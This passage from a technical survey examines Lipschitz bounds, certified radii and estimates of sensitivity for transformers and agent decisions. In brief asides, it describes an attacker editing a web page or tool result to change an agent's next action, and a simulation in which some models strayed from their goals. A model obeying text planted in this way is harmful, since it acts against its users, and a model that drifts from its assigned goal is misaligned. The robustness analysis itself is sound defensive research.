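| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
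| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

The hard cap more closely approximates cutting off every singular value at the limit. An "activation" here is a single entry of a vector inside the network.

The model with a bound of 10 is a poor language model. Its average loss of 5.05 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text, 2.8 billion tokens instead of 0.7 billion. The caps did have a practical benefit, because the same network failed to train when it had neither caps nor normalization layers.

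LipsFormer is an earlier transformer design, originally for images. As Luo and colleagues describe, it replaces each troublesome component with a Lipschitz one. CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries without dividing by their spread, cosine similarity replaces the dot product in attention, and the residual connections have adjustable weights. LipsFormer controls the norms of the weight matrices only at the start of training, so its final bound depends on the trained weights. Newhouse and colleagues found that its official code sets ε, the small number that prevents division by zero in the cosine similarity, to zero, which may rule out any finite bound. They used ε = 0.000001 instead, which contributes a factor of 1/√ε = 1,000 to the bound of every attention step. They trained it with Muon to make the comparison fair, since AdamW gave only 22.7% accuracy.

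Small bounds are easier to reach on an easier task. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 2 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. With a bound below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly and had a loss of 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger public baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Raising the bound to 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. But a character has only a few dozen possible values, while a token has tens of thousands, and with only three layers, fewer factors multiply into the bound.

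### The certified radius at 10²⁶⁴

For a margin of 10, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of about 10/10²⁶⁴ = 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, is about 9 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is about 10²²³ times larger than the radius. For an embedding entry equal to 1, the nearest other bfloat16 values are about 0.996 and 1.008, so the original input is the only one within the certified radius that the computer can store.

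Even the radius of 10⁻²⁶³ is too large, because Newhouse and colleagues measure the change in the logits by its RMS over the whole vocabulary, and a single logit can change by much more than the RMS. Correcting for this divides the radius by about 300 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. At the same margin, the radius for the model with a bound of 10 falls from 1 to about 0.003. Two unrelated embeddings with an RMS of 1 are about 1.4 apart, so the bound couldn't certify this model's choice against the replacement of a single token either.

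The bound also means little without the margin. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 divides both the Lipschitz constant and every margin by 1,000, so the radius doesn't change.

### Is the network really that steep?

A network can have a huge bound because it really is extremely steep somewhere. But the product rule gives the same number when each layer strongly amplifies disturbances in some direction and no disturbance lines up with all of those directions as it passes through the layers.

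Suppose a matrix A multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 1/10, and a matrix B does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Applying A and then B returns the original vector, so the true constant of the pair is 1, but the product rule gives 100. Over 24 alternating layers, the rule gives 10²⁴, while the true constant is still 1. If all 24 layers are A, the rule also gives 10²⁴, which is then the true constant.

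Brau and colleagues call the product bound typically "overly pessimistic" for trained networks. Builders of certified image classifiers avoid the problem by using orthogonal matrices, which stretch every direction by exactly 1, so the product of their constants is exact. *LipNeXt* (2026) says such matrices make tight bounds possible, but notes that attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, as Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) note in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, so there is no known fast method for telling in general whether the product bound is tight or loose.

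On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, while the rough calculation above allows vectors to reach an RMS of about 10²⁰. The layers therefore enlarged vectors far less on this text than they could in the worst case. Most of the bound's 264 orders of magnitude come from allowing for worst-case growth that did not occur in this batch.

Small activations don't imply that the model is insensitive. The function sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches a million. Conversely, an activation of 148,480 could be nearly the same for every input, and would then add almost nothing to the baseline's sensitivity. The batch also consisted of ordinary text, while an attacker would look for unusual inputs.

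Small activations wouldn't make the bound small either. Even if no vector in the network ever has an RMS above 1, the same rough calculation with weight norms of 16 still gives about 10⁵³. A smaller bound requires information about how the layers line up with each other, which weight norms don't contain.

If the logits stay within a range of 1,000, a slope of 10²⁶⁴ could last only for a distance of 10⁻²⁶¹, so it hardly matters whether any input reaches it. But with a margin of 10, a slope of 10,000 near a real input would already cut the certified radius to 0.001, and the evidence from activations can't rule out such a slope.

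Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness directly in one case, comparing two small image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 15 and 7,619. Attacks had to change the images more to fool the network with the lower bound. This suggests that lowering the bound can make a network more robust in practice, but a result from three-layer classifiers may not hold for a transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

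### Larger models since 2025

Later work has constrained weights in much larger language models, mainly to make training more stable. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) reports experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model with about 1 billion parameters active at a time, and a 200-layer model. *Muown* (2026) reports that the spectral norms of the weights drifted upward when a 500-million-parameter model was trained with Muon alone. Fixing the length of each matrix row stopped the steady growth and prevented a training failure at a high learning rate. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) lists several more methods of this kind.

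Constraining every weight matrix is not enough to give the network a useful bound. Newhouse and colleagues applied a cap of 8 to every weight matrix, and the bounds still ranged from 10¹⁰⁵ to 10¹³⁴. No published language model appears to have improved on their trade-off between accuracy and an enforced bound. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz transformers were better suited to stable training than to certification.

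Furuya and colleagues designed a transformer that avoids the doubling another way. Their attention block subtracts its output from x instead of adding it, and they choose the matrices so that the subtraction is a step downhill on a bowl-shaped function. If the step is not too long, it never moves two points further apart. This resembles the earlier block that returns −x, except that this one has weights to learn. They prove that such transformers can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the current token's vector and has a fixed finite Lipschitz constant in the context, on a bounded set of inputs and for contexts of any length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training on text would find them.

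The constant of 1 also applies only to changes in the current token's vector while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove that the transformer has a finite constant, which depends on the number of layers and the range of inputs, but they don't limit it to 1. An agent's tool results are part of the context, so this weaker guarantee applies to changes in them.

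## Estimating the sensitivity of a trained model

Bounds computed from weight norms alone can reach 10²⁶⁴, so it makes sense to examine the finished model instead. Methods for doing this give either an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant or a lower estimate of it. An upper bound may overstate the constant, so the certified radius it gives may be too small but is never too large. A lower estimate proves that the model is at least that sensitive somewhere, but it can't support a certificate.

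In the earlier example, a margin of 3 and a constant of 6 gave a radius of 0.5. If the developer used a lower estimate of 2 instead of the true constant, the calculated radius would rise to 1.5, and a disturbance of size 0.6 might flip a decision that the developer believed secure.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear map, and its spectral norm is easy to compute. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all the on-off patterns that some input can produce. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns, and 100 have about 10³⁰.

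Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. They started from the problem of choosing numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 to maximize a certain sum of squares, which was already known to be NP-hard. They then built a network whose on-off switches correspond to the σs, so any fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would also solve that problem.

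The theorem is about the hardest networks, and the local Lipschitz constant of some small trained networks can be computed exactly. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, wrote the search over patterns as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, took about 69 seconds on average for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. If it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis considered it unlikely to scale to very large image classifiers.

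Jordan and Dimakis also proved that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Cook (2026) briefly explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, so the theorem no longer rules out such a method. Jordan and Dimakis's conclusion may still follow from the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, if the graph problem used in their proof is hard enough under that assumption alone. Scaman and Virmaux's result doesn't rely on the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't help anyone compute Lipschitz constants, because the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

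### Upper bounds from semidefinite programming

The product rule does not account for how neurons in neighboring layers interact. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, which accounts for some of these interactions. It replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies, then looks for the smallest Lipschitz constant that follows from all the inequalities together.

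A network with two neurons is small enough to do by hand. Let

r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The weights are (1, 1) in the first layer and (1, −1) in the second. Both have norm √2, so the product rule gives a bound of 2.

Now take two inputs that differ by d, and let e₁ and e₂ be the resulting changes in the two ReLU outputs. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so e₁(d − e₁) ≥ 0 and e₂(d − e₂) ≥ 0. The output of the network changes by e₁ − e₂, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

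d² − (e₁ − e₂)² = (d − e₁ − e₂)² + 2e₁(d − e₁) + 2e₂(d − e₂).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This gives a bound of 1, which is exact. The proof depends on choosing the right multipliers for the two inequalities, which here are both 2. For a larger network, LipSDP finds the multipliers with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem solvable in polynomial time.

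Fazlyab and colleagues described three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the example. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate, but its bound can be invalid. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) contains a counterexample in which this version accepts an arbitrarily small constant for a function shaped like a cosine, so only the other two versions can support a certificate.

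The other obstacle is network size. On a 9-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. The largest network in the experiments had 50,000 hidden neurons in 500 layers and took about 12 minutes. But Fazlyab and colleagues had split it into blocks of five layers and multiplied the bounds for the blocks, so they still used the product rule between blocks.

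Later work has made the method faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, broke the one large matrix condition into many smaller ones without losing accuracy. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, bounded the local constant and added a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their programs were intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first built a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

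A transformer the size of BERT has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 feed-forward blocks and applies them at every position, so a context of 1,000 tokens produces about 37 million activations. LipSDP can describe softmax, but it assumes a network that alternates between fixed weight matrices and activation functions, and attention doesn't fit that form because it multiplies its inputs by each other. LipSDP also bounds the global Lipschitz constant, and dot-product attention has no finite global constant unless its inputs are bounded.

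### Relaxations over a region

Other methods bound the sensitivity only within a chosen region, by passing a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Luo and colleagues describe one called Fast-Lip, which sorts the ReLU neurons into three groups: always on in the region, always off, and undecided. It then assumes the worst case for every undecided neuron. This relaxation allows combinations of neuron states that no real input produces, so the bound can be too high, but it is never too low.

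Jordan and Dimakis use a function that makes a good test case:

h(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This simplifies to h(x) = x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the constants of the three terms gives a bound of 4. Over a region around zero, a relaxation can't determine whether each neuron is on or off. It allows for both being off at once, which would make the slope 2, because it doesn't track the fact that one of them is on at every input except zero. Over a region that contains only positive numbers, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so the bound is exactly 1. Relaxations generally get tighter as the region shrinks.

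Losing this kind of information widens the bounds more in a transformer. Suppose that two tokens both have the value 10, that a disturbance can move each by up to 0.1, and that each attention weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights always add up to 1, so the weighted average must stay between 9.9 and 10.1. If we track each range separately, we have to allow for both weights being 0.4 or both being 0.6, which gives an average anywhere from 7.92 to 12.12. That range is 21 times too wide, and it becomes the input range for the next layer. Relaxations built for transformers, such as DeepT and an earlier method by Shi and colleagues (2020), lose less information because they track linear expressions in the input instead of ranges alone.

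### Power iteration

A developer who only wants the sensitivity at one context needs the spectral norm of the Jacobian J there. For a long context, J is too large to store. With 100,000 tokens, 4,096 numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of 50,000, J would have about 2 × 10¹³ entries and take up about 41 terabytes in a 16-bit format.

Power iteration finds the norm without forming the matrix J. It uses automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, to multiply vectors by J or its transpose Jᵀ. Each multiplication takes roughly as much compute as running the model a few times.

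1. Choose a random change v to the embeddings and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Jv, the change in the logits that v would cause if the model were linear. The length of Jv is the current estimate.
3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv), scale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops growing.

Each round enlarges the part of v that J stretches most, relative to all the other parts, so v turns toward the most sensitive direction. Take the matrix

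J = [3 0; 4 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows, and start with v = (1, 0). Then Jv = (3, 4), which has length 5. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives (25, 20), which scales to about (0.781, 0.625). In the second round, Jv is about (2.343, 6.247), with length 6.672. The third round gives 6.7077. The true spectral norm is √45 ≈ 6.7082.

The estimates approach the spectral norm from below because each one is the stretch of an actual direction, and the spectral norm is the largest possible stretch. An unlucky start can make the method miss the spectral norm completely. If v points along (1, −1), every round gives √5 ≈ 2.236, the smaller of this matrix's two singular values. A random start almost never hits such a direction exactly, but progress is slow when the two largest singular values are close. Luo and colleagues note that the error depends on the ratio of these two values raised to the power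 of the number of rounds.

Scaman and Virmaux used power iteration to find the norms of single layers, including convolutions whose matrices would be awkward to write out. A linear layer has the same Jacobian at every input, so one calculation covers them all. But if the iteration stops too soon, the layer norms are slightly too small, and their product is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. The Jacobian of a whole transformer changes with the context, so the result applies only to the input where it was computed.

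If only one decision matters, such as "allow" versus "refuse", a developer can skip the iteration. The difference between the two logits is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient. The length of that gradient is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference at that context.

### Sampling, attacks and CLEVER

To estimate sensitivity over a region, we could compute gradients at many random points and keep the largest. This gives a lower estimate, since the steepest point may lie between the samples. (At an exact kink, software can get the slope wrong in the other direction. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns 2 for the slope of h at zero. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every ReLU network, the standard rules give valid slopes everywhere.)

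Adversarial search also gives lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. If an attack finds two inputs 0.1 apart whose outputs differ by 2, the constant is at least 20. If an attack changes the model's decision, the safe radius is smaller than the change the attack made to the input. A failed attack doesn't establish a safe radius, because a better attack might succeed.

CLEVER, a method from 2018, estimates the steepest slope near an input, even if no sample landed on it. It computes gradients at random points around the input, records the largest in each batch, and fits a curve to those maxima. In extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a highest possible value, and CLEVER uses the fitted highest value as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This statistical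 estimate can be higher or lower than the true constant, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that estimating a network's sensitivity from gradients at random samples can badly underestimate it. In the paper's example, a staircase function in front of a sensitive network rounds every input number to one of 255 levels per unit. The network works almost as before, but its output is now flat except at the edges of the steps. Random samples practically never land on an edge, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, which a staircase is not, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz and produces the same error. The paper also points out that rounding inside a computer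 can cause the same failure without any warning to the user.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the method uses the logits, so saturated sigmoid outputs can't mask the gradient, and that a large number of random samples is likely to include points outside the regions where gradients vanish. It accepted that layers with no usable derivative, such as rounding, needed separate treatment. This matters for language models because storing activations in 8 bits to save memory adds a rounding step to the network.

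### How far apart the estimates are

Scaman and Virmaux calculated upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant for the same trained networks. Their method, SeqLip, improves on the product rule by checking how well the most-stretched directions of neighboring layers line up.

| Network (2018) | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Highest lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
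| Fully connected, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |
| AlexNet | 36 million | 5.5 million | none |

The fully connected networks had 20 neurons per layer and took only two numbers as input, so a fine grid could cover the inputs, and the lower estimates should be close to the real sensitivity. By those estimates, sensitivity less than tripled from 4 layers to 10, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. At 10 layers, the product bound is over 1,100 times too high, and SeqLip is still about 140 times too high.

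The convolutional networks classify images of digits, which have too many pixels for a grid. Their lower estimates come from simulated annealing, a randomized search for the steepest point. On the 10-layer network with two inputs, the same kind of search found only 5.8, a third of the grid's estimate. The true constant of the 10-layer convolutional network could therefore be well above 108, and where it falls between 108 and the upper figures is unknown. The SeqLip figures for the convolutional networks come from a faster approximate version, which doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

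The best explanation for the gap is that the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that if each layer stretches mainly in one direction, and those directions are random, each activation step lowers the achievable stretch by a factor of about π. Five layers have four activation steps between them, so the total factor is about 100. Trained layers are not random, so this factor suggests how much a bound could improve but shouldn't be used to correct one.

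Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compare each method with the exact answer on two networks. One was the digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, tested on small regions around images. The other had hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons and was trained on artificial data.

| Method | Type of result | Error, digit classifier | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower estimate | −42% | −33% |
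| CLEVER | statistical | −37% | +28% |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimate was too low on one network and too high on the other. An estimate 37% below the true constant makes the radius 59% too large. No upper bound was best on both networks. The comparison slightly disadvantages LipSDP because it bounds the global constant under the Euclidean norm, while the exact figures are local and use a different norm.

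Jordan and Dimakis also followed one network through training and found that the estimates moved further from the true constant as training went on. A falling upper bound therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less sensitive. In another experiment, a standard penalty on large weights raised the exact constant compared with no penalty, while training on adversarial examples kept it lowest.

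None of these networks uses attention, and all except AlexNet have at most a few hundred thousand weights. No exact value is available for a large language model, so a developer can't tell how much of the gap comes from the bound being too high and how much from the search missing a larger value.

### What an estimate at one context tells an agent developer

Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient only estimates the radius, because it uses the slope at a single point. With a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6, the estimate is 0.5, but if the slope jumps to 60 at a distance of 0.01, the decision can flip at about 0.06.

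A developer can compute the gradient separately for each part of the context to see whether the next action is more sensitive to the user's instructions or to a web page the agent has just read. Comparing estimates on the same test contexts before and after fine-tuning can also show whether a decision has become more fragile. A high estimate proves that the model is sensitive at the tested point, but a low one doesn't rule out high sensitivity at nearby points.

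Even a test of thousands of contexts can miss steep ones that long rollouts often reach. If a developer tests 3,000 contexts drawn at random from past runs and finds none that are dangerously steep, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of such contexts are steep. But a rollout of 1,000 steps visits 1,000 contexts. If each had a 0.1% chance of being steep, independently of the others, 63% of these rollouts would still include at least one steep context.

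Even this calculation assumes that future contexts resemble the tested ones. An agent writes much of its own context, so one unusual action can produce a context unlike any in earlier runs. For example, measurements on the clean runs in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation would have included none of the inherited histories that led some models to stray from their goal.

The contexts an agent meets also depend on more than chance, because anyone who can edit a page the agent reads can search for a tool result that changes its next action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible tool results of 1,000 tokens.

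## From continuous scores to discrete tokens

A transformer reads and writes whole tokens, so even a small Lipschitz constant would not be enough to bound how much its output text changes when its input text does. The smallest possible edit to the input text is much larger than the changes that existing certificates cover, and an arbitrarily small change in the logits can replace one output token with another.

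### Whether a certified ball reaches another word

A certified radius describes a ball of vectors around the embeddings that the model received. Almost every point in that ball corresponds to no text at all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings. If someone replaces a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′, the certificate covers the edit only if

L · ‖e − e′‖ < m,

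where m is the margin and L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits. With the earlier values of m = 3 and L = 6, the two embeddings would have to be less than 0.5 apart.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured such distances in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. For each of the model's 30,522 tokens, the paper found the nearest other token, taking the largest difference in any single entry as the distance. The closest pair was 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbor was 0.106. The paper's certificates covered radii of 0.001 to 0.002. The distance between the closest pair is 15 times the larger radius, and the median distance is about 50 times that radius.

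They also tried to certify the next token of the smallest GPT-2 at a radius of 0.002, and succeeded for 20 of 50 inputs. This result is slightly weaker than a proof because it relies on a sampled estimate of how far the network departs from a linear map, doubled for safety. But the certificate allows every token in the input to move at once, and one that covered a change at only a single position might hold at a larger radius.

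Zhang and colleagues state that they, like earlier work on verifying transformers, defend against continuous attacks rather than word substitutions. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, describes a similar ball as capturing synonym substitutions, but adds that relating its size to actual edits requires a separate calibration. An experiment in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) suggests how different the two kinds of change are. Perturbing the embeddings substantially altered the model's internal representations, but the nearest token to each perturbed vector was still the original one. Someone who can only edit a web page can't make a change like that, so a certificate against it is of little use to an agent that reads web pages.

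One can instead start from the text and bound how far an edit moves the embeddings. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1. Replacing a token changes one column by a vector of length √2, so k replacements move the embeddings by at most √(2k) times the spectral norm of the embedding matrix. Inserting a word can move the embeddings further, because every later token shifts by one position and almost every column may change.

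In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) give an approximate bound for token replacements that doesn't need L. They add random noise of size σ to the model's weights and average a safety score over the noisy copies. If the average is 0.9 for some prompt, it stays above 0.5 as long as the replacements move the embeddings by less than about 1.28σ in total. For Qwen2.5-7B they tested σ = 0.003, which gives a distance of 0.0038. Some pairs of tokens have very similar embeddings, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, but Chen and colleagues say that only a small fraction of replacements are this harmless. They consider full certification over tokens intractable.

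There is also a reason why the condition should fail for some replacements. Suppose an agent ought to delete old files if the last backup passed and keep them if it failed. Let F be the logit for "delete" minus the logit for "keep", with F = 3 after "passed" and F = −3 after "failed". Then L times the distance between the two inputs is at least 6, which is twice the margin. No valid bound can certify the decision across this edit, and nobody would want it to. What the developer wants is a certificate that covers "passed" → "succeeded" and excludes "passed" → "failed". A ball can do this only if "succeeded" is the closer of the two, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. (Certificates can also count changed tokens directly, although those in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) cover only prompts that differ in a few tokens.)

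### A logit gap of 0.001

Suppose the agent that is freeing up disk space gives "delete" a logit of 5.000 and "copy" a logit of 4.999. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), it writes "delete". If a disturbance raises the logit of "copy" by 0.002, to 5.001, the agent writes "copy" instead, and every later context is different too.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that another token overtakes the top one exactly when its logit gains more on the top token's logit than the original gap between them. If no logit moves by more than δ, the gap can shrink by at most 2δ, so the top token stays the same whenever 2δ is smaller than the gap. In the example, this holds for any δ below 0.0005.

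Beyond this limit, the size of the original disturbance stops mattering, because the new context differs by at least one whole token. Below it, greedy decoding picks the same token as before, and the disturbance leaves no trace in the new text. Choosing a token can therefore erase small errors as well as magnify them. A Lipschitz constant describes this step poorly, because it is zero wherever one token clearly scores highest and infinite at a tie. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) perturbed embeddings instead of text to control the size of the change, and accordingly found that runs separated in jumps.

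### What survives under sampling

A model that samples its tokens behaves better, at least on average. At temperature 1, if "delete" and "copy" are the only candidates, the disturbance raises the probability of "copy" from 49.975% to 50.025%. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, and here it is 0.0005. In general, if no logit moves by more than δ, then at temperature τ

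total variation distance ≤ δ/(2τ).

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, proves the underlying inequality for softmax in a few lines. Lee divides the logits by τ, then moves them in a straight line from their old values to their new ones over one unit of time. The i-th scaled logit changes at a rate cᵢ between −δ/τ and δ/τ.

1. The probability pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄), where c̄ is the average of the speeds, weighted by the probabilities.
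2. The sizes of these rates add up to the average distance of the speeds from c̄.
3. That average is at most the standard deviation of the speeds, which in turn is at most half their range, or δ/τ.
4. Over one unit of time, the changes in probability therefore add up to at most δ/τ. The total variation distance is half this sum.

For δ = 0.002 and τ = 1 the bound is 0.001. The actual change was half as large because only one of the two logits moved. If "copy" had gained 0.002 and "delete" had lost 0.002, the change would have been almost exactly 0.001, so the bound can't be improved for small shifts. At τ = 0.1 the bound rises to 0.01. As τ approaches zero it becomes vacuous, which is unavoidable because greedy decoding can switch tokens after an arbitrarily small change in the logits.

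The inequality is useful only when δ is small. In the transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained to a Lipschitz bound of 10, replacing one token with an unrelated one could move the logits by about 14. Even if no single logit moved by more than that, the inequality would bound the total variation distance at temperature 1 by 7, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1.

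A tiny change in probabilities can produce completely different runs because sampling picks a single token. To sample a token, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "delete" if the number is below the probability of "delete". The disturbance lowers that probability from 0.50025 to 0.49975. Two runs that use the same random number agree unless it falls between these values, which happens on average once in 2,000 draws. When it does, the undisturbed run deletes the files and the disturbed run copies them.

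With larger vocabularies, too, the random draws can always be paired so that the two tokens differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between their distributions. This guarantee describes how often the tokens differ across many runs. It covers only one token, so a bound for a whole rollout must allow for a possible difference at every token generated.

### Truncated sampling and expert routing

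Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and this cutoff brings back some of the discontinuity. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose p = 90% and three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two reach 90%, so the third is discarded. If the first token falls to 59.9% and the third rises to 10.1%, the first two no longer reach 90%, so the third is kept and its probability after the cutoff jumps from zero to 10.1%. The total variation distance between the original and changed distributions is 0.001 before the cutoff and 0.101 after it.

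Top-p truncation discards at most 1 − p of the probability, so it moves a distribution by at most 1 − p. Truncating two distributions therefore adds at most 2(1 − p) to the distance between them, or 0.1 for p = 0.95. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has no such limit. If k = 2 and three tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can replace one of the kept tokens with the discarded one, which moves half of the probability.

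A similar jump can happen inside the network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward block with many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring of three experts, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.999, and weights the two by a softmax. The weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second, and the block's output jumps by about 0.27 times the difference between those two experts' outputs. The jump does not shrink as the gap between the scores shrinks, so such a network has no finite Lipschitz constant from embeddings to logits, even on a bounded set of inputs. A router would avoid this if it gradually reduced an expert's weight to zero before dropping that expert.

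The bounds from earlier sections can still hold in a region where no routing choice changes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) uses the same idea to bound how well such models generalize from their training data. The proof fixes one routing pattern, bounds how the output responds to the weights within it, and then accounts for every possible pattern. For 48 layers, 1,000 tokens and 8 active experts out of 128, its formula allows about 10⁶²⁹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. A certificate for one decision needs to cover only the pattern in use, but it would have to show that none of the 48,000 router choices changes anywhere within the radius.

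### Evidence from rounding errors

Rounding errors provide a natural experiment because they change the logits slightly while the text stays the same. In the first section's terms, they change the model rather than the context. They depend on the order of additions because computers round after every operation. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

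*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes a test in which Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 at temperature zero. They generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

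The company found that such differences arise from how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. This differs from the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

Rounding can also affect whether an answer is correct. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. They compared three number formats: bfloat16, FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps more digits, and the 32-bit FP32. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups was as follows, in percentage points:

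| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
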